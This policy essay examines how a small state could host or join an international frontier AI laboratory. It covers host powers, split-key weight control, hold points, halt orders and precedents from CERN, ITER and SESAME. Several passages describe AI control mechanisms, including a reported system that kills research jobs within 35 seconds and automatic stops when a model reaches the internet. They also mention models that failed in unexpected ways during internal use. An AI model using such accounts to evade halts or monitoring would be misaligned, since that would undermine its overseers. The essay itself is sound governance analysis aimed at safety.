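Suppose ten countries build a laboratory with 100,000 American chips in a small European state. The host pays 10% of the cost, and the United States is not a member. The host agreement makes the premises, equipment and data inviolable and provides for arbitration. Appointing a director takes two-thirds of the votes. A member other than the host keeps an encrypted copy of the model weights.

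| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | What law forbids it | What physically prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off electricity | The host's grid operator, on government orders | Seconds | A supply clause, if the founders obtained one | Batteries and generators, until the fuel runs out |
| Enter the site | The host's police | Hours | Inviolability, except in an emergency | Locks and guards, briefly |
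| Detain or exclude staff | The host's police and immigration office | Hours to detain someone, weeks to delay a visa | Immunity for official acts and a clause on entry | Very little, though some staff can work from abroad |
| Revoke a licence | The host's regulators | Days to months | The host agreement, if an arbitrator can review the decision | Nothing, but the host must use another power to enforce it |
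| Stop chip supply | The US government | Days to block a delivery, a year or more to hurt the laboratory | Nothing, unless the United States has made a treaty commitment | A stock of spare chips |
| Copy or delete the weights | Staff with access, or police who obtain the drives and keys | Minutes to delete, about an hour to copy | Inviolability of data and property | Encryption against copying, and backups against deletion |
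| Appoint the director | Members with two-thirds of the votes | Months | The treaty, if the members break its procedure | The host can keep the winner out of the country |
| Stop payments | Each member's government | Months | The duty to contribute | A reserve fund |

The host pays a tenth of the cost and holds the first four powers. The other members pay the rest and mainly hold the powers to choose the director and to stop payments, which take longer to work than any other power except control of chip supply. Under normal conditions these members would run the laboratory, because the host would have no reason to interfere. In a crisis, the host could stop the work before the council met.

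The host could also come close to taking over. It would already have the chips, the electricity and the drives that store the weights. The drives alone would be useless if the weights were encrypted with keys held abroad. But the site must be able to decrypt the weights during training, so a raid then might give the host everything it needed except the engineers' cooperation, and some of the engineers might be its own citizens.

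The United States holds only one power, but that power would matter more in a dispute. If the host closed the site, the other members would have the weights but no chips to run them on, and they would need American chips to rebuild quickly. The United States could then help them or refuse. It could also put pressure on the host before any dispute began. BIS has said it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion of its rules. A small state that depends on American trade might use its powers over the laboratory on America's behalf, so choosing a small host would not necessarily make the laboratory neutral.

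### Second design: three sites and two consents

Now suppose the same countries build three data centres in three member states, each with a third of the chips. Each site keeps an encrypted copy of the weights, and any training run needs the consent of two of the three hosts.

The founders could enforce that consent by splitting the decryption key. The usual method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the founders choose the line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first host receives 10, the second 13 and the third 16. Any two hosts can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One host alone cannot work out the key, because lines through its single point can start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely from a single holder.

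Splitting the key prevents any one host from starting a training run alone. But once two hosts have combined their parts, the machines doing the training hold the whole key, and the country where they are located might extract it. The founders could reduce this risk with chips that keep the key inside protected hardware and stop unless two hosts renew their consent every day. Sastry and colleagues include this kind of multiparty control among their ideas for preventing risky training runs. However, a government that can examine the hardware for months might defeat protections that would stop an ordinary thief.

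The founders would lower the risk of a complete stoppage by splitting the laboratory across three sites, as long as training can continue on two. Suppose each host has a 5% chance of blocking its site in a given year, and the three decide independently. A single-site laboratory then has a 5% chance of having to stop. With three sites, work stops completely only if at least two hosts block theirs, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. If one host blocks its site, a training run that would have taken 60 days takes about 90 days on the remaining chips. If training needed all three sites at once, however, the chance of a stoppage would be 14%.

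Keeping copies of the weights at more sites raises the risk of theft. If each site has a 5% chance of losing its copy, the chance that at least one does is also 14%. The split key makes a stolen encrypted copy useless, but a thief could use a copy taken from the chips during training. The founders would accept a higher risk of theft in exchange for a much lower risk that one government could stop them.

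This design changes how much one government can achieve by using each power. The legal protections are the same as for the single site, and each power works just as fast.

| Power | Who holds it | What one government can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off electricity | Each host, at its own site | Remove a third of the chips | Stop the other two sites |
| Enter the site | Each host, at its own site | Seize chips and an encrypted copy | Decrypt that copy from its own part of the key |
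| Detain or exclude staff | Each host, on its own territory | Remove the people at one site | Keep them out of the other two countries |
| Revoke a licence | Each host's regulators | Close one site | Close the laboratory |
| Stop chip supply | The US government | Stop new deliveries to all three sites | Switch off the chips already there |
| Copy or delete the weights | Staff with access, or a host that breaks into machines during training | Delete one copy, or perhaps extract a usable one | Delete every copy |
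| Appoint the director | Members with two-thirds of the votes | Bar the director from one site | Bar the director from the others |
| Stop payments | Each member's government | Withhold its own share | Withhold the others' shares |

Stopping this laboratory takes at least two of its three hosts acting together. Those two could also keep running it without the third, since they would have two-thirds of the chips and enough parts of the key. The founders should therefore avoid choosing two hosts that usually follow the same ally. If both depended on one country for defence, their decisions would not be independent, and the calculation above would understate the risk.

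The second design does not reduce the laboratory's dependence on American chips, because all three sites use them. Using separate sites would not avoid the American limit on embargoed users either, because BIS adds up computing power across data centres that share their work. If each site provided 300 H100s for Chinese institutes, they would count as 900 and exceed the limit.

The rule of two consents also has a weakness for safety, because two hosts could continue a training run that the third thought was dangerous. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) more clearly separates the power to stop the project from the power to use the weights. It proposes nine founding members, with data centres spread among them and "kill switches" available to the leaders of all nine. If engineers can make such a system work, decrypting the weights would need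 the agreement of six of the nine, which would make the project hard to take over.

That is a sensible order of priorities, but frequent stops would be expensive. If each of nine governments could stop the project alone and had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one stop that year would be 37%. The damage would be limited if a stop ended after a few days unless other members confirmed it. The proposal also gives the United States 52% of the votes and puts half of the computing power there. The American government could not lawfully decrypt the weights without five other founders, but it would hold half of the chips and control the supply of new ones, so it would be in the best position to start again if the project broke up.

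### How far CERN and ITER are a guide

Experience at CERN and ITER is most useful for understanding the powers a host country has because a laboratory is on its territory. An AI laboratory's staff would need visas, as ITER's do, and its buildings would need the same protection from the host's police as CERN's. In both cases, the distribution of votes is a poor guide to who could stop the work. The legal tools used at those facilities would also suit an AI laboratory with modest changes.

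The comparison is weaker on timing, because someone with the right access could copy a frontier model within hours. Arbitration can restore a site or order compensation, but it cannot undo the copying of a model. An AI laboratory therefore needs more of its protection (encryption, split keys and copies abroad) in place before a dispute starts.

Chip suppliers also have no close equivalent at either facility, because their leverage would last as long as the laboratory needed new chips. The countries that make ITER's main components are members with duties under the treaty, but the United States could control an AI laboratory's chips without being a member.

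The most important difference is what a host would gain by misusing its position. France and Switzerland have had little to gain from seizing a reactor or a collider, so their long record of restraint is weak evidence of how a host would behave with a frontier model on its territory. A government could value such a model more than its reputation as a host, especially if it feared that another country was about to build a better one.

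## What a small state can ask for

A small state that hosts an AI laboratory could cut off its electricity in seconds, but this would be a poor way to make the laboratory safer. It would stop harmless work as well as dangerous work, and the government still would not know what the laboratory's models could do. The other members would probably treat it as a hostile act. The host's negotiators should try to exchange crude powers like this one for precise powers that the other members accept in advance. A member that does not host the laboratory has no such power to exchange, so it needs votes, inspectors and a contribution whose withdrawal would set the laboratory back.

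### Terms for a host

| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law | The host's AI safety law binds the laboratory despite its immunity | Without this, the laboratory could ignore an order and no court could enforce it |
| Hold points | The regulator must approve large training runs, internal use of new models and release of weights, and has 14 days to decide each time | Each step creates dangers that tests at the step before may miss |
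| Inspectors | Named inspectors may enter at any hour, read logs and test models on site, but may not take weights away | Inviolability would otherwise let the director turn them away, and the ban on copying reassures the funders |
| Staff reports | Anyone who works there may report a danger directly to the regulator, and foreign staff who do so keep their residence permits during any dispute | Inspectors see only part of the work |
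| Halt orders | The regulator may stop a job immediately, but the order lapses after 14 days unless an independent panel extends it | Some dangers cannot wait for a hearing, and a fixed limit makes the power harder to misuse |
| Funding | The regulator receives a fixed share of the project budget for five years at a time | A small state could not afford it alone, and an annual vote would let funders punish a refusal |

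The members should agree to all six in outline before they choose a site. The terms can then apply to every candidate, so no rival gains by offering less. Afterwards, limiting the laboratory's immunity would mean reopening the treaty. If the host waited to insist until construction had given it more leverage, the funders would have little reason to believe that safety was its motive. Details such as the number of inspectors and the format of safety reports can wait for the host agreement.

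ITER's Article 14 is a good model for the first term. Funders may object that it would let the host change the rules later. The host could promise to apply any new rule to companies on its territory as well, but that promise would give funders little protection in a country with no other frontier developer. The host should also let arbitrators strike out a rule that has no safety purpose.

A regulator with 60 staff, at €250,000 each including overheads, would cost €15 million a year. The laboratory's own monitoring could cost far more. At the rate reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it would use the equivalent of 20,000 chips at a laboratory with 100,000. The negotiator should make sure the budget covers this monitoring too, or managers will have to choose between it and research.

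### Three hold points

A hold point for training needs a threshold high enough that a small regulator can handle the number of applications. A laboratory with 100,000 chips would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about three days, so it could start more than 100 such runs a year. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 29 days, which would limit applications to at most a dozen a year. Better methods will let developers build more dangerous models with less computing power, so the agreement should also require approval when a model passes agreed tests of its abilities.

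Developers have begun to accept the principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. But a developer can set aside its own rules. OpenAI's policy promises to halt development of a model that reaches its highest risk level until adequate safeguards exist, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes that policy as voluntary. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed its work in August after early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI made that decision itself and could have reversed it without outside approval.

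Internal use needs its own hold point because testing does not catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models in external use and only "in some cases" to internal ones. If the only hold point came at release, a laboratory that used its models mainly for its own research could avoid review almost entirely.

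The third hold point, on releasing weights, should be the strictest, because no later order can recall them.

### Carrying out a halt order

A halt order is useful only if someone can carry it out quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how the control system stops a job. When monitoring software or a person triggers a stop, the system marks the job's number as terminated. The next time the job sends a model a request, the software running the model checks the number and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored copies of earlier permissions must first expire. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the system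 works again. OpenAI has applied the control system to all its frontier research jobs.

This is much better for a host than cutting the electricity, because the regulator could stop one job and leave the rest running. But the check happens when a job requests output, so training on existing text, which involves no such requests, would probably need a separate switch. Stopping a job also does nothing about copies of the weights. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a fast halt is technically possible, but OpenAI decides when to use its own system, so the account doesn't show that an outside regulator could rely on one.

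The agreement should give the regulator's duty officer a direct way to stop a job by entering its number, and inspectors should test this without warning on small jobs. The agreement could also require an automatic stop in defined cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

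Deciding to halt an activity will usually take longer than halting it. In September, OpenAI's staff paused an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to The Next Web (2026). A regulator could adopt the same rule, which puts the burden of proof on the laboratory. The regulator would then have to give written reasons within a day, and the panel would have the rest of the 14 days to review them. If the laboratory withheld evidence that the panel needed, the halt should continue past the deadline. A bill in committee in the United States would create a similar power, letting the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents.

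### What Jordan gained and paid

Jordan hosts SESAME, a synchrotron near Amman. The ring-shaped accelerator produces intense X-rays and other light for studying materials. The project's members include Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority. Germany offered the parts of an old Berlin machine to start the project, and seven governments bid to host it. Egypt and Iran withdrew before the final vote in April 2000, and the project's interim council chose Jordan by a large majority, with Armenia second, according to CERN Courier's *Jordan is first choice for SESAME synchrotron site* (2000).

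Jordan's King Abdullah promised a site, a building and access for scientists from anywhere in the world. Herwig Schopper, the first president of SESAME's council, said in Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* that no other country could have met those conditions. Jordan therefore won the right to host SESAME partly because it could admit people its neighbours would have turned away. It also pledged $1 million a year for five years towards running costs, according to ICTP's *Jordan to Host SESAME Synchrotron* (2000).

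*Status of the SESAME Centre* (Toukan, 2022) lists what each party had contributed by January 2017. Jordan provided land, a building and a power line worth $12.8 million, and its royal court gave another $3.4 million. Together these came to $16.2 million, or 19% of the contributions' total value to the project of $86 million. Jordan also paid part of a $15 million joint contribution with Israel and Turkey, and its share of the running costs. The European Union, although only an observer, gave $18.4 million, slightly more than the $16.2 million from Jordan and its royal court.

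In return, Jordan obtained a research centre that it could not have built alone. *SESAME: A Beacon of Light in the Middle East* reports that the machine has produced science since 2018. Jordan also has influence through Khaled Toukan, who in April 2026 was both the centre's director and chairman of Jordan's Atomic Energy Commission, according to Yarmouk University's *The 14th Jordanian Workshop for Users of the Synchrotron Center* (2026). An AI laboratory should not copy that arrangement, because a director who also runs a national agency will struggle to convince the other members that he does not take instructions from the host.

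Jordan has little formal power over SESAME. The *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications* give one vote to each of the eight members and one to UNESCO's representative. Setting the budget, appointing the director or moving the seat out of Jordan takes a two-thirds majority, or six of the nine votes, so Jordan needs three allies to block any of these decisions. A move is very unlikely now that the accelerator is in place.

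Jordan could not make the other members pay on time either. It finished the building in 2007, but engineers did not complete the main ring until November 2016. Political upheaval across the region put funding in doubt in 2011, according to Physics World's *Uncertainty hits SESAME project*. Physics Today's *SESAME participants put politics aside to fund synchrotron* (2012) reported that Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey agreed in 2012 to provide $20 million between them. By January 2017 the project had received $15 million of this, none of it from Iran.

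This reverses the usual obsolescing bargain, because the host had sunk its money first and then depended on the others. Under SESAME's statutes, members did not have to pay until Jordan had committed to supplying the land and buildings, but Jordan had no matching protection. A small host should ask for such protection. For example, it could build the first data hall once the funders have deposited the money for the chips that will fill it, and the second only after those chips arrive.

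SESAME's annual budget also rose, from $3.6 million in 2016 to $5.5 million in 2018, while its planned electricity use doubled. In 2019 it opened a solar plant about 30 kilometres away to meet its electricity needs, according to EPS News' *SESAME becomes the world’s first large accelerator complex to be fully powered* (2019). The EU helped to pay for the plant. Electricity would matter far more to an AI laboratory, so a small host should settle who pays for new power stations and grid connections before it promises a supply.

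A generous promise of access still depends on ordinary officials to carry it out. Physics Today's *Progress and problems with Middle East light source* quotes Schopper saying that Jordan guaranteed entry for everyone, but DW reported that Jordanian customs could spoil a scientist's plans for a day visit.

### Other small states with an interest in AI

Several small states have started with projects that cost less than a frontier laboratory. Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network in 2024 to give researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers, and Geneva is due to host an international AI summit in 2027. Singapore made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The following year it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. Finland and Luxembourg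 helped found the European Future AI Initiative.

Networks, meetings and testing centres give a government little leverage over anyone's training runs, but they do give it the staff and contacts that a host's regulator would need. A government can start any of these without waiting for a treaty, so a state that hopes to host a laboratory in five years would do well to open a testing centre now.

### Terms for a partner

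A partner should join early, while the founders are still writing the rules. When Canada announced a new multilateral defence bank in July 2026, the eight other countries that had pledged support included Albania, Latvia and Luxembourg. According to Reuters' *Nine countries commit to global defence bank, Canada says* (2026), the founding group would define the bank's first policies. At SESAME, the first six participants approved the method for dividing the budget, and later members had to accept it.

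The partner should then look for allies. Suppose a laboratory has 15 members with one vote each, and approving a large training run takes two-thirds of the votes. Six members could block it. If votes followed payments, six states that each paid 3% would have only 18% of the votes and could not block anything, unless decisions also needed a minimum number of supporting states. A large funder could break a blocking group of exactly six by winning over one member, so seven or eight would be safer. If each member of that larger group paid for two specialists, the group would have 14 to 16 technical staff and would not have to rely on the director's papers.

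A blocking coalition can stop only decisions that need a vote. The partner should therefore insist that large runs require the council's approval. Otherwise, the director could start one and the coalition would need a two-thirds majority to stop it.

A small state's support for another country's bid is worth most just before the final ballot. The state cannot expect as much as Japan secured for giving up its bid to host ITER, but it might obtain a testing centre or the storage site for the laboratory's encrypted backups, either of which would give it a role in safety. It should insist that the treaty include the promise.

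A partner can contribute computing time instead of sending all its money abroad. EFAI's governments plan to do this, and the European Commission's new RAISE scheme for scientists also accepts computing capacity from companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). A state that owed €20 million a year could instead supply 10 million chip-hours at €2 each, or about 1,140 chips running continuously. The state would own the machines and could stop supplying time if the laboratory broke its safety rules.

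The partners need to agree on how to value such gifts. Toukan's table lists Germany's donated accelerator parts at about $10 million, but their value to SESAME at only $4 million. It lists other donors' equipment for experiments at $23.3 million, but its value to SESAME at half that. The price of an hour of computing on a chip will probably fall every year. If it fell by 30% a year, a partner that had promised €20 million of computing time a year would have to supply about 20 million hours in the third year, twice as many as in the first. The partner should promise a number of hours on a named type of chip rather than an amount in euros.

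Seconded inspectors may be the best value of all. For perhaps €1 million a year, a partner could lend three or four specialists to the host's regulator. They would learn things that council papers leave out, and the host would gain expertise it lacks. During the secondment, they should take instructions only from the regulator, but have the right to warn every member of a serious danger. Sending them into the laboratory in pairs, with each inspector from a different country, would make spying harder.

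### Four objections

A small country may have only a handful of people who can judge a frontier model. Secondments and a budget of €15 million a year would help, but it matters more that the laboratory would have to prove its case. A regulator can notice that a safety report leaves out a test, or that two results conflict, without being able to build a model. The shortage of experts would still be a problem when deadlines are short, since 14 days is not long to examine a complicated file. The regulator should be able to reject an incomplete application on the first day, so that the 14 days begin only when the evidence is complete.

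Rival sites could offer weaker rules, and the largest funder may want the laboratory for itself. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly fund an AI institute at an American university, partly to reinforce American leadership. A small state cannot outbid a country like the United States, but it can ask the members to fix the safety terms before they invite bids. Common terms would bind every bidder, so a state that wanted strict rules would not lose to a rival offering weaker ones. This argument should appeal to developers too. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, whereas common rules would bind its rivals as well. If the members refuse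 common terms, the small state should expect to lose the bid or to win it by giving up the powers it wanted.

Large funders can also retaliate after the site is chosen. They might delay payments, restrict trade or, for the United States, hold up chip deliveries. No clause can rule this out, but the host can make retaliation less useful. If its law forbids ministers to instruct the regulator, putting pressure on ministers will not lift a halt. If the review panel includes experts from the funders' own countries, a funder that punishes the host for a halt the panel has upheld will be disputing a decision that experts from its own country helped make. A reserve equal to six months of running costs would protect the laboratory from late payments. A very dependent state may still give in, and it should think hard about whether to host at all.

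The fourth objection is that an international inspectorate would do more for safety than a joint laboratory. Hold points at one laboratory do not constrain the companies that build the most capable models. Chatham House argued in a 2024 essay that a "CERN for AI" would probably not control the leading systems and would depend on companies for information about them. It suggested that organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, might be better examples to follow.

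This argument is right about where most of the danger lies. But an inspectorate needs the United States and China to admit its inspectors, which a small state cannot bring about. A laboratory can start with whichever governments are willing. It could also prepare for inspections by letting inspectors practise on real models and by testing whether halt orders work. Its treaty could allow the same inspectors to visit companies in any member state that agreed. If the leading AI powers became willing to accept inspections, a small state that cared mainly about safety should put its diplomats and money into the inspectorate first. It could also offer to host the inspectorate, as Austria hosts the IAEA.

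### A host that pays 10%

Suppose a small state bids to host a €10 billion laboratory with 100,000 chips for five years and offers to pay 10%, or €1 billion.

| Term | First request | What it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for local firms | 20% of spending | 10% |
| Computing time for its own researchers | 10% | 5% |
| First director | One of its own citizens | An open competition |
| Time to decide at a hold point | 30 days | 14 days |
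| Length of a halt before the panel must agree | 30 days | 14 days |
| Regulator's income over five years | €100 million | €75 million |
| Safety law that binds despite immunity | Yes | No change |
| Binding approval at all three hold points | Yes | No change |
| Inspectors' access and protected staff reports | Yes | No change, apart from a ban on copying weights |

The funders will ask what the safety terms cost. Over five years they would cost roughly €535 million, or 5% of the project, and the other members would bear about €480 million of that. The laboratory spends €2 billion a year, or about €5.5 million a day. If four hold points a year each left half the laboratory idle for a week, they would cost €77 million a year, or about €385 million over five years. One complete halt of 14 days would add €77 million, and the regulator would add €75 million.

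The host's concessions are worth slightly more than that to them. Giving up 5% of the computing time frees 5,000 chips, worth about €440 million over five years at €2 per chip-hour. The host also gives up €1 billion in contracts, which would earn firms elsewhere another €100 million at a 10% profit margin. It can therefore present its safety terms as what it receives in return for these concessions.

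The funders might then offer to cut the host's contribution from 10% to 8% if the regulator's approval became advisory. That would save €200 million, which would tempt a finance ministry. The host should refuse, because it could still cut off the laboratory's electricity but would have no lawful way to stop a single dangerous run. If the funders insisted, it could withdraw its bid and join as a partner paying 3%, which would leave it €700 million to spend on a testing centre, seconded inspectors or an inspectorate.
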